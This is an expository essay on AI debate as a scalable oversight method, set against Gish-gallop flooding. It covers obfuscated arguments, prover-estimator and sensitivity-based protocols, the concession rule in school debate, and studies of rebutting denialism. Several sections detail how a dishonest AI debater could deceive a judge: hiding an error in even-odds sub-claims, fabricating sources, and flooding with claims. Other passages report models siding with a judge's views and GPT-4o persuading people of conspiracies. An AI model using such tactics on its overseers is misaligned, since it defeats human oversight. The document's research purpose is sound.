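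Temple rejects Brandolini's law on these grounds. According to a dictionary of Critical Fallibilism, he thinks people believe the law because they picture argument as a points system, in which each supporting claim earns ten points and the critic has to take them all away. In his view, an unsupported claim earns no points, so a critic can answer it completely by asking "Source?", which takes less effort than making the claim.

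This is a good answer to the crudest kind of flood, in which a debater makes 20 claims and supports none of them. The opponent can point that out in one sentence that covers all 20. However, the judge has to agree that an unsupported claim counts for nothing, and a language model can invent a source about as easily as it invented the claim. The opponent would then have to check 20 sources. The dictionary entry concedes that fabricated sources can take real research to check.

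Criticisms can also be false. A reader who replied to Temple's post mentioned the canals that astronomers once reported on Mars, and argued that one has to weigh an observation against a theory before deciding which to give up. Temple answered that he calls a criticism "decisive" if it and the idea it attacks cannot both be true, and that a decisive criticism can still be wrong. But a judge who accepts this still has to find out which of the two is false.

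Temple's argument also implies that relying on joint supports, which makes a dishonest debater easy to refute, leaves an honest one open to a flood of false objections. Since one bug is enough to condemn a program, a dishonest critic who raises thirty objections to a good program wins if the judge believes any one of them. Cross-examination avoids this only because Bob may name just one gate.

### Do models argue better for what they believe?

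If lying is harder than refuting a lie, we might expect debaters to argue less persuasively for positions they think are false. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They put 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions to each model five times and treated its most frequent answer to each one as its belief. They then reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer. In the debates, each side had three turns of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner.

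The models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, which the researchers take as support for Irving and colleagues' central claim. But a version of GPT-5 compared the arguments each model had written for and against its own belief, and rated those against the belief as better, especially in clarity and relevance. When the models read a description of a judge likely to disagree with them and could choose which side to defend, they also tended to choose the judge's side over their own.

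The experiment provides little evidence about refutation cost. Both sides had the same number of turns and about the same number of words, and nobody measured how hard any claim was to refute. The questions had no agreed correct answers, so the results cannot show that truth wins either. A simpler explanation for the main finding is that a model may do better on its own side because that side has the better arguments. Carro and colleagues note that some positions are easier to defend than others, particularly in dilemmas where one option is clearly worse. They had the models argue both sides, which makes the comparison between models fairer but does not separate a model's belief from the strength of the position.

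## Whether an honest debater can afford to find the flaw

One refutation can be enough, but the honest debater must first find an error, which is harder when errors are rare. Suppose a dishonest debater makes 20 short claims, half of them false. An opponent who checks three at random has an 89% chance of picking at least one false claim. If the debater instead gives a single argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is false, three random checks have a 0.3% chance of finding the false step, and 100 checks have only a 10% chance.

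Most Gish gallops are like the list of 20 shallow claims, which an opponent with enough time could deal with one by one. The 1,000-step argument is an obfuscated argument if the opponent can only guess where the flaw is.

### Physics debates at OpenAI

Researchers at OpenAI came across obfuscated arguments while testing debate on people. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems in which the debaters knew the subject and the judges did not. The researchers recruited the judges online and kept those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

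The researchers could stop many dishonest tactics by changing the rules. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes described a problem about icebergs floating in water, in which a debater used "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice together with the air bubble inside it, whichever suited the point. The remedy for AI debaters is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what it meant, and the copy has no information about which answer would help. Another rule let a debater give up a small part of its score to choose which point to pursue. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can use that choice to expose it and recover the lost points.

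The payment rule fails against an obfuscated argument because the honest debater doesn't know where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. No one knows an efficient way to find the two primes, although quick tests show that the number isn't prime. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors and supports this with two statements, that it has none below some number X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one statement is false but can't tell which.

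In the earlier prime-counting game, Bob could always point to the false half because he could count the primes himself. A debater who could always identify the false half here could factor RSA-2048. Its smaller prime factor is below 2¹⁰²⁴, so about 1,024 correct choices between halves would identify it.

The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint. When the honest debater offers a proof that the quick test is reliable, the dishonest one can reply that the proof contains a mistake it cannot locate. The judge then sees each debater allege an error in the other's argument without being able to point to it. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would succeed, because the honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. They were more worried about arguments that look like honest ones.

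### Hiding an error from both sides

The two researchers give a recipe for such arguments. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. It picks some other claim A, which both debaters think is as likely to be true as false, and makes two statements:

A is true, and if A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two statements is false. If A is false, the error is in the first. If A is true, the error is in the second, because it leads from a truth to a falsehood, which is the only case in which logicians count an "if" statement as false. The debater doesn't know which statement is false either, so it cannot reveal where the error is.

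The dishonest debater can defend either statement by splitting it again with another even-odds claim. Two rounds produce four statements, only one of which is false, and ten rounds produce 1,024. In a debate that follows one line of argument, the dishonest debater needs to split only the statement its opponent picks, so it writes just 20 statements in ten rounds. An opponent who has to guess at every split will reach the false statement in one of every 1,024 debates on average. This asymmetry is far larger than Brandolini's ten to one, and it doubles with each round.

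The debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build arguments of this kind for every physics question they were studying. They couldn't find a feature that would let a judge recognise and reject these arguments, because honest arguments about the same problems were also long and depended on many steps. Two honest arguments had around 30 steps each when less than half had been written out. Where the debaters finally disagreed, the largest gap was between about 100% and 96% certainty. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

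An honest debater can also lose by admitting doubt. Suppose it says that a step has a 98% chance of being right, and its opponent says 99.99%. If the judge favours whoever put more confidence in what turns out to be true, the opponent wins 98% of the time. Researchers therefore proposed scoring debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities, so that an overconfident debater loses more points on the one step in 50 that fails than it gains on the other 49. This gives debaters a reason to be honest about uncertainty, but it doesn't help anyone find the flaw.

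One reader of *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater start a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. This is difficult when an expert's suspicion rests on experience. For example, a physicist may feel that a problem has a cleaner solution without being able to prove this to a layperson.

It is unclear how often debaters could use the tactic in practice. Barnes told Filan that her group had not "robustly experimentally shown" that people can produce such arguments at will. The group had built some examples and looked them over, but had not systematically asked other experts to find the flaws. She also said that an argument about mechanics sometimes looked suspicious to her because arguments from energy are usually simpler, but that she would have no such sense in quantum physics. She was still pessimistic, and thought the problem made debate significantly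 less powerful than the group had hoped. The experiments may even understate the danger, since language models could be better than people at producing such arguments.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge may be able to trust a large argument only if random checking would reveal its flaws. This could happen if the argument is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless it contains many flaws. Later theoretical work developed both possibilities.

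### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the first debater to carry out the whole task in written steps that a human could check. Cross-examination then settles the dispute.

The researchers call the method doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. For a task of T steps, the debaters' work grows in proportion to T log T, only slightly faster than the task itself, while the number of human judgements stays the same. The honest side can win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. Answering a flood of a million written steps therefore takes the honest debater somewhat more than a million steps of work. This is a lot, but it doesn't double with every round, as it does in the recipe for hiding an error.

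People don't always agree about a step, so the researchers also give a version that treats human judgement as probabilistic. In their example, an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. It leaves out a study that it says has a clear methodological flaw, and estimates that three quarters of human raters would agree. If the second AI objects, the judge asks human raters about that study. The first AI wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

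Small errors in many such estimates could add up to a wrong conclusion, so the researchers limit how much these errors can affect it. If changing the probabilities of the human judgements by up to ε can change the probability of the final answer by at most Kε, the number of human judgements the judge needs grows with K². For a task of a million steps, the saving disappears once K reaches about 1,000, because K² is then about a million.

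The method also needs an argument short enough to write down in full. For a large change to a company's software, the first AI would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works. An AI may also reach a correct answer in a way that it can't turn into a reasonably short argument people can check. Irving and colleagues had hoped that debate would work in such cases, because the debaters would write out only one branch of a huge argument. Doubly-efficient debate gives up this advantage to avoid obfuscated arguments.

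### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, the debaters again follow a single branch, but the opponent no longer has to say which sub-claim is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues released the method in June 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. The debaters have unequal roles. Alice, the prover, defends an answer, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely various claims are to be true.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
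2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few sub-claims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points from him, and if it differs in the opposite direction, she loses points to him.
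5. Alice chooses the sub-claim to debate next, and they repeat steps 2 to 5 with that sub-claim.

In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and the points depend on how far Bob's probability was from the human's verdict. Later rounds carry more points, so Bob can't gain by lying at the start and switching to the truth before the end. Alice also receives some points at the beginning if her answer fits Bob's estimate.

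Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. In the original form of debate, Bob would have to guess. Here he says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice must then pick a sub-claim on which she thinks he is wrong. Nine times out of ten she will pick a true one, where his figure is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the next error in the same way, the gap shrinks to about one point. She gains very little, because she can't show that his doubts are misplaced unless she knows something he doesn't.

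A dishonest Bob can misuse this freedom to doubt. Suppose Alice makes an honest argument with 100 sub-claims, all true and all needed for the conclusion. Bob says that one of them is false, but that he can't tell which. He gives each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true and the conclusion a 0% chance. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but Alice can show only that he was off by one percentage point on whichever sub-claim she chooses.

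Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by requiring Alice's argument to be stable. If the probability of each sub-claim changes by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion must change by no more than ρε, where ρ is a limit set in advance. The argument with 100 sub-claims fails this requirement unless ρ is at least 100, because changing the probability of each sub-claim by one percentage point can move the conclusion from certainly true to certainly false. They suggest that a programmer could meet the requirement by supplying so many tests that the case for the program would survive doubts about any one of them.

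The 2025 version defined stability using conditional probabilities (how likely one sub-claim is, given the others), which left an error in the proof of the main theorem. The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each sub-claim.

Under the corrected theorem, an honest Alice can secure a certain score if she has a stable argument and knows the answer to every sub-claim. The theorem also guarantees that, for every Alice who often answers wrongly, some Bob can keep her average score below that level, even if she uses unstable or obfuscated arguments. An honest Alice may lose if her only argument is unstable, so the method can reject a true answer.

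Bob's work is comparable to Alice's only if she uses few sub-claims in each round. With q sub-claims, the bound on his work includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is over a billion when q is 10. The procedure for constructing Bob also needs the correct answers at every step, so developers can't run it and would have to hope that training finds a similar strategy. Even then, the guarantee covers only Alice's average score over many questions, so the verdict on any particular question could still be wrong.

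### Checking a few sub-claims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that makes Bob's task much simpler. He works out how much Alice's argument depends on each sub-claim and then picks one at random. He no longer estimates how likely anything is to be true.

In their example, Alice is an AI agent that has written a social science paper, and one of her claims is that a statistical assumption in it is justified. Everyone agrees in advance to accept this claim if most published papers on the subject are correct and support the assumption. For each published paper, there is a sub-claim that the paper is correct and supports the assumption.

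Alice marks every sub-claim true or false. Her marks must lead to the answer she gave, or she loses at once. Bob then calculates how sensitive her argument is to false marks, and she loses if it is more sensitive than the rules allow. Otherwise he draws one sub-claim at random, and Alice defends her mark by splitting that sub-claim into smaller ones and marking those. The process repeats for a fixed number of rounds. A human then judges the one small claim that remains, and Alice wins if her mark agrees with the human's.

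Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers support the assumption, or 40 out of 60, when there is no majority in its favour. At most 30 papers can then support it, so at least 10 of the 40 marks are false. Bob draws one of the 40 at random and has at least a one in four chance of catching a lie. If a human can judge each paper directly, ten independent draws expose Alice with a probability of at least

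1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%.

A dishonest debater gains nothing by making the list of papers longer. If Alice cited 4,000 out of 6,000, at least 1,000 of the 4,000 marks would have to be false, so one draw would still have at least a one in four chance of finding a false one.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption. If even one of those 50 is marked falsely, there is no majority. Checking one of the 50 at random might have only a 2% chance of finding the error, and Bob might have to check them all to be certain. Under Li and colleagues' rules, he can win without checking any papers. He shows that one error would reverse the conclusion, and Alice loses because her argument is too sensitive.

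Most cases lie between these two. The table shows what happens with 99 papers when there is in fact no majority.

| Papers Alice marks as supporting | Fewest false marks | Chance that one draw finds a false mark | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column gives the fractional block sensitivity, which measures how easily a few well-hidden errors could reverse a conclusion. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, and any set of sub-claims whose errors would reverse the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that all the sub-claims can have under this condition.

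In the example with 60 papers, it takes 10 errors among the 40 supporting papers to remove the majority. If each of the 40 has a weight of 1/10, any 10 of them weigh 1, and the total weight is 4. When 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one error is enough, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50. One error is also enough to defeat an argument that needs all n of its sub-claims to be true, so its sensitivity is n.

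Bob also uses the weights to choose a sub-claim at random, picking each with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the weights of her false marks must add up to at least 1, so his chance of picking one of them is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity. Li and colleagues show that this is the same quantity as the stability limit ρ in prover-estimator debate, and their protocol works for the same class of problems.

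Their guarantees are stronger, however, because they hold for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

### The price of each extra round

Ten draws are enough in the example because a human can judge each paper directly. When a sub-claim needs splitting again, Bob has to pick a false one at every level to reach an error the human can see. If there are d levels, each with a sensitivity of at most ρ, his chance of doing so is at least 1/ρᵈ. Running the debate roughly ρᵈ times gives him a good chance of exposing a false answer, and multiplying the number of runs by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the question's length makes this almost certain.

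With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false answer, and running about 190 debates exposes it with 95% probability. That is far fewer than the number of end points in the full argument, which has 99³, or about 970,000, if each claim splits into 99 sub-claims. But the number of debates needed still grows about fourfold with each level. At ten levels, the guaranteed chance of exposing a false answer in a single debate is only 1 in 4¹⁰, or less than one in a million.

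Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better without stronger assumptions. If every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker needs at least 0.8 × ρᵈ human judgements to be right at least 90% of the time, or 52 in the example with three levels. This holds even if the checker can see the whole argument and has an honest Bob to help. A checker who looks at fewer end points will probably miss some set of errors that would reverse the conclusion, and so can't reliably tell a true argument from a false one.

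The proof of this lower bound treats human judgement as a black box that people can question but not look inside. Complexity theorists have found much more powerful methods for computations whose code they can read. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could adapt those methods to human judgement, but they hope a weaker assumption might still allow progress.

### Which floods fail, and which true arguments fail with them

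The random draws work best against a long list of evidence with a wide margin. They also work well against the 20 separate supports discussed earlier, each of which would establish the conclusion by itself. If the conclusion is false, all 20 claims must be false, so any draw exposes a false claim and the sensitivity is only 1. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Alice can lose on any mark she makes.

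A real gallop rarely comes with an agreed rule for combining its claims. A creationist who mentions fossils, radiometric dating and polonium halos doesn't say how many of these points have to be right for the conclusion to hold. Li and colleagues need everyone to accept a simple rule, such as a majority vote, before the debate begins. Without one, Bob can't calculate the sensitivity, and the judge doesn't know how a false claim affects the conclusion.

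The rules also protect an honest Alice from a critic who raises thirty objections, because Bob can only pick a sub-claim or object that the argument is too sensitive. Whether it is too sensitive can be calculated. But if the argument needs every one of its parts, a dishonest Bob can win with the sensitivity objection alone.

Many good arguments are like this. A mathematical proof with 100 essential steps has a sensitivity of 100. A legal contract can depend on the position of a comma, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* mentions misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Evidence can also be closely divided without being misleading. If the limit is 4 and exactly 60 of the 99 papers support the assumption, an honest Alice loses even though she is right. Raising the limit to 6 would let her win, but in a debate with three levels the number of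 repetitions would rise from about 64 to about 216.

The honest debater can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a different argument, since she needs only one that is stable enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of a case in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. This would help where the sensitive steps are purely mathematical, but not where a contract's meaning depends on how a court would read one sentence. If an argument about the contract is short enough to write out in full, doubly-efficient debate may still work, but only if small differences in human judgement can't change the result.

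The theory also assumes that an honest Alice marks everything correctly. Suppose she is right that two thirds of the papers support her claim but has misjudged one in 20 of those she marked as supporting it. Ten draws would then include at least one mistake about 40% of the time. A judge could try to tell her from a liar by counting mistakes, since a liar would average at least two and a half in ten draws and she would average half of one, but Li and colleagues' guarantee for honest debaters doesn't cover that rule. The theory also treats the human's final verdict as correct, whereas the physics judges in the 2020 experiments were sometimes asked to be more certain than they could reasonably be.

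The papers proposing prover-estimator debate and Li and colleagues' protocol report no experiments on language models. Developers would have to find out whether models can split real questions into stable sub-claims and whether they learn the strategies in the proofs through training.

An honest debater may know the right answer but have no list of sub-claims for anyone to check. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write an argument that would justify that confidence to a layperson. A model may likewise rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. Barnes told Filan that the model could defend the rule in a debate only by stating how well the rule had worked on each part of the training data, and that an efficient model would not have kept those records.

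## Whether every claim has to be answered

An honest debater may find every error in its opponent's speech but lack the room to explain them all. If the judge treats silence as an admission, the opponent gains from every claim left unanswered. American students have debated under this rule for decades, and many responded by talking as fast as they could. Irving and colleagues want AI debates to do without the rule.

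### Spreading and the concession rule

In policy debate, teams of two students argue for and against a proposed government policy. If a team doesn't answer one of its opponents' arguments, the argument is called "dropped", and judges have traditionally treated it as conceded. According to an article in America Magazine, a dropped argument counted as true "no matter how inane it was", so some teams tried to make more arguments than their opponents could answer. They did this by "spreading" (a blend of "speed" and "reading"), which means reading prepared arguments aloud very fast.

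According to the magazine, these speeches often exceeded 300 words per minute, and Sounding Out!'s *Easy Listening* (2012) gives a top speed of about 400. Ordinary conversation is about 150. A six-minute speech holds 2,100 words at 350 words per minute, compared with 900 at conversational speed. A former high-school debater told the USC Digital Folklore Archives that teams also share their written evidence, because people can read it much faster than they can hear it.

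Nobody knows who invented spreading. Some people credit David Seikel and Mike Miller, who made up a dominant University of Houston team in the late 1960s, but Miller says the practice was already a couple of years old by then. Complaints about fast delivery are much older. Many of today's criticisms appear in a 1918 article by Chas F. Lindsley, a professor at the University of Minnesota, according to The 3NR (2020), a blog about policy debate. By the 1990s spreading dominated American school debate. Its defenders say it lets debaters go deeper into a subject than they could in a slower debate aimed at an untrained judge.

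Spreading favours the side with the worse arguments because of the concession rule, which requires the judge to treat any unanswered claim as proven. Speed alone wouldn't favour that side, since it shortens claims and refutations alike. Without the rule, a weak claim would count only as much as the judge believed it. With it, the judge in the earlier example of 20 false claims would have to accept all 15 that the honest debater had no room to answer.

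Organisers have tried to slow debaters down mainly by creating new formats. Public forum debate, which began in the early 2000s, has speeches of two to four minutes, with three-minute periods between them in which the debaters question each other. The Big Questions format, from 2016, requires a conversational speed and tone. In the National Educational Debate Association, a college league, half the judges are not debate coaches, and judges can give both teams a loss if neither argues as a public advocate should.

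Nobody seems to have measured speaking rates before and after these changes, so it is hard to say how much they achieved. In 2018 spreading was still standard in Lincoln–Douglas debate, an older one-on-one format. It has also reached public forum, which was designed for slower speech. *A Stand Against Spreading in Debate*, a student's blog post, describes a public forum round in which an opponent spoke at 400 words per minute, though one student's account can't show how common this is. Debaters still have a reason to spread wherever judges count dropped arguments as conceded.

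AI debaters write their arguments, so a limit on speaking speed would not affect them. But the concession rule works just as well in writing as in speech.

### How much silence tells a judge

Without the concession rule, a dishonest debater could ignore the one objection that refutes its argument and talk about something else. The rule also discourages judges from supplying their own answers and gives them an easy way to pick a winner. If a debater had every chance to reply to a claim and didn't, its silence is some evidence that it had no good reply.

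The strength of that evidence depends on how much room the debater had. Suppose a judge gives a claim a 10% chance of being true. The honest debater never disputes a true claim, and it has enough room to refute 95% of the false ones. If it doesn't mention this claim, the probability that the claim is true rises to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 69%.

Now suppose that the opponent has flooded the debate and the honest debater can refute only a quarter of the false claims. Its silence then raises the probability to just

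0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.75) ≈ 13%.

Under the concession rule, the figure would be 100% in both cases. That is a tolerable approximation when debaters have room to answer everything, but a very bad one when they face far more claims than they have room to answer. A judge could keep most of the rule's benefit by counting silence against a debater only when it had enough room to reply or ignored an objection that its opponent had singled out as decisive.

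Prasad and Nguyen (2025) applied the concession rule to language models in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. They ran 60 debates on six policy motions between pairs drawn from ten models. They told the debaters that the judge would require them to address every major opposing argument, count dropped arguments as conceded, and give less weight to replies that came only in the final speech.

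The concession rule probably did little harm in these debates because the same instructions kept the number of arguments small. Each opening speech contained two or three arguments, and the rebuttal had space for three replies, each of which had to quote the claim it was answering. If a developer used the rule in a debate without those limits, a model could win by making more arguments than its opponent could answer. The study can't show whether the rule helps false claims win, since its policy motions had no agreed correct answers. The AI judges were also unreliable. They agreed unanimously in only 38.3% of the debates, and the side opposing the motion won 71.7%.

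Prasad and Nguyen mainly studied the models' confidence, and their results suggest a further difficulty. On average, the models put their chance of winning at 73% before seeing any opposing argument and at 83% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up rating their chances at 75% or more. A debater that can't answer every claim has to work out which ones damage its case most, and a model that grows more confident whatever its opponent says may be bad at this.

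### One reply to many claims

An honest debater can often answer several claims together. Suppose its opponent lists 12 cities where crime fell after the police adopted a new method, and all 12 figures come from a report that left out every city where crime rose. The honest debater only has to point out this omission. If 20 false claims fall into four such groups, and refuting a group takes 60 words, the same as refuting a single claim, the full reply takes 240 words instead of 1,200.

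A debater can also accept the claims for the sake of argument and show that they don't support the conclusion. The debater has to do this when all the claims are accurate, but it works against false claims too, because it doesn't require finding out which ones are false. Even a judge who counts dropped arguments as conceded should accept this response, since a conceded claim still has to bear on the conclusion.

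If the claims have nothing in common, the honest debater may do best to refute the strongest one and ask the judge to infer that the others are no better. That inference is reasonable if the opponent agrees that this was its best claim. Otherwise the opponent can say that the honest debater picked an easy target, and the two will spend their remaining words arguing about which claim was strongest. The honest debater can avoid this by first asking its opponent which claim it relies on most. If the opponent refuses to name one, the judge can take that into account.

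All of these replies are easier to prepare when the flooder is predictable. The Talk.Origins Archive's *Debating Creationists* summarises Richard Trott's advice for debating Duane Gish, which includes learning Gish's standard presentation and evasions beforehand. An AI debater needn't have a standard presentation, but it may still rely on a few standard tricks.

### Naming the technique

Vaccine deniers make many claims, but most concern one of five topics: the threat of the disease, alternatives to vaccination, effectiveness, trust and safety. Deniers also tend to use the same five techniques. They cite fake experts, demand the impossible, allege conspiracies, select evidence that suits them, and misrepresent facts or reason badly. *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) concludes that a scientist who learns five replies, one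 for each topic or one for each technique, is ready for most debates on the subject.

Six online experiments with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States tested both kinds of reply. Five were about vaccination against dysomeria, a fictional disease, and one was about climate change. Every participant heard or read an interview with a science denier. In one of the messages, the denier said that nobody should have to accept a vaccine that wasn't 100% safe. An advocate for science then gave a topic rebuttal, a technique rebuttal, both, or no reply. For the topic rebuttal, the advocate presented facts about the vaccine's safety. For the technique rebuttal, the advocate explained that the denier was demanding the impossible, because no medical product, including aspirin, is completely safe.

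The researchers measured people's attitudes (for example, towards vaccination) and their intention to act on them, before and after the debate. The table gives the differences between versions of the debate, measured in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A positive number means the version named first left people more favourable to the scientific position.

| Comparison | Attitude | Intention |
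|---|---|---|
| After the debate vs before it | −0.32 (−0.46 to −0.17) | −0.21 (−0.35 to −0.08) |
| Any rebuttal vs no reply | 0.49 (0.37 to 0.60) | 0.57 (0.46 to 0.68) |
| Technique rebuttal vs no technique rebuttal | 0.31 (0.22 to 0.41) | 0.31 (0.20 to 0.42) |
| Topic rebuttal vs no topic rebuttal | 0.21 (0.04 to 0.38) | 0.33 (0.24 to 0.43) |
| Both rebuttals vs only one | 0.14 (−0.04 to 0.32) | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) |

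The effect of each kind of rebuttal appears smaller than the effect of any rebuttal because some people in each comparison group heard the other kind. Neither kind was clearly better. The European office of the World Health Organization had recommended combining them. Using both may have helped slightly, but the intervals include zero, and the estimates were close to zero in the largest experiment, which had 921 people. An advocate with limited room apparently loses little by using only one kind.

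Rebuttal didn't fully undo the denier's influence. In five of the six experiments, people were usually less favourable to the scientific position after the debate, even when the advocate replied. According to *A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake*, the WHO guidance also advises people to avoid giving the denier centre stage, advice that an AI debater can't follow.

The denier in the experiments also made only a few points, and the advocate had time to reply to them. So the experiments show that naming a technique works about as well as giving the facts when each reply answers a particular message. Schmid and Betsch didn't test whether one explanation of a technique would protect an audience against 20 claims that use it.

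Technique rebuttals also vary in how much work they take. Anyone who reads a demand for perfect safety can see that it is impossible to meet. But to show that an opponent has cherry-picked its evidence, a debater has to know what other evidence exists, and to expose a fake expert, it has to check the person's qualifications. A dishonest debater can make the same accusations. If it accuses an honest opponent who cited six good studies of cherry-picking, the opponent has to explain how it chose them, which takes longer than making the accusation.

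The honest debater can name the Gish gallop, telling the judge that its opponent has made too many claims to answer and that silence about some of them is not an admission. This corrects the mistake of treating silence as agreement, but it doesn't show that any of the claims is false. A debater with a weak case could say the same about an opponent who has a lot of good evidence. The complaint is more convincing after the debater has refuted two or three of the claims.

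### Later tests of rebuttal

Later experiments mostly confirm that replying is better than silence. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed a mock television discussion to 887 people in three laboratory experiments. In the first, with 101 psychology students, the denier again did damage and a rebuttal reduced it, although the evidence for an effect on intentions was weak.

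The researchers also tried putting five advocates against one denier, instead of three against three. They found no evidence that having more advocates helped, even when all the guests spoke. A short warning before the discussion did help, whether or not an advocate replied. It explained that giving both sides equal time can make a fringe view look as well supported as the scientific consensus. This is encouraging for AI debate, because a judge can read a warning once and apply it to any number of claims. However, the participants were highly educated and the warning was about false balance, so a warning about flooding would need its own test.

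Schmid and Werner (2023), in *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, asked 3,226 Americans to read invented social media exchanges about vaccination or genetically modified food. In the third of their four experiments, a polite rebuttal improved attitudes by 0.41 standard deviations compared with no reply, and one full of insults and swearing improved them by 0.32. Every rebuttal both explained what was misleading about the denier's message and added facts, so the study does not compare technique rebuttals with topic rebuttals.

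One trial found no benefit from rebuttal. Till, Niederkrotenthaler and Naderer (2025), in *Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer*, randomly assigned 470 adults to five groups. Four groups watched a German YouTuber call medical science a lie, and three of these also saw critical comments that gave facts, attacked him personally, or did both. Participants tended to find the factual comments the most informative and trustworthy, but no type of comment changed the video's effect on their attitudes. This is weak evidence against rebuttal, because the participants were mostly friendly to science and the video had hardly changed their attitudes. The personal attacks were also not technique rebuttals, since calling a speaker stupid doesn't explain what is wrong with the argument.

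Researchers disagree about how well corrections work in general. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) defends a meta-analysis that found attempts to debunk science misinformation do not succeed on average. Butler and colleagues had objected that this result came from combining two different kinds of effect in a single estimate.

The order of speeches may matter more in a debate than on social media. *A technocognitive approach to detecting fallacies in climate misinformation* describes earlier research in which corrections that explained a misleading technique worked equally well before and after the misinformation. Corrections that only gave facts failed when the misinformation came afterwards. If this holds for debates, an honest debater who speaks before a Gish gallop should use some of its words to explain the misleading technique it expects.

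### AI-assisted refutation

Refutations written by a language model can also change people's minds. The best-known evidence comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the study, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. The model tried to talk some of them out of the theory and discussed an unrelated subject with a control group.

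The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. About a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. The model replied within seconds to evidence that a person might have needed hours to look up, which suggests that refutation doesn't have to be slow.

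The model could do this partly because other people had already done the research. Investigators and journalists have spent decades answering theories about the Kennedy assassination and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a model trained on their writing can repeat what they found. A dishonest AI debater can invent a claim that nobody has investigated, and the honest debater then has to find the error itself.

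Follow-up work suggests that the model persuaded people mainly with facts. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues varied the model's instructions and found that its effect largely disappeared when it had to persuade people without facts or evidence. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect doesn't depend on special trust in machines.

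In a follow-up, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4o argue for or against it. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, so the success of the 2024 conversations doesn't show that true claims have a natural advantage with a listener who hears only one side. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting the theories. This suggests that its case for them relied on false claims, which an opposing debater would have had a chance to expose.

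When the model answered a participant's evidence in these conversations, nobody replied with ten new claims or accused it of evading the point. The model also had no word limit forcing it to choose which claims to refute, and it could produce far more facts than the participant could check.

A judge's task also differs from a participant's. The participants had agreed to discuss one of their own beliefs in private, and they could become slightly less confident in it without giving it up. Most still leaned towards the theory afterwards, which counts as a success when the aim is to weaken a belief. A judge who leaned towards the wrong answer after hearing both sides would give the dishonest debater the win.

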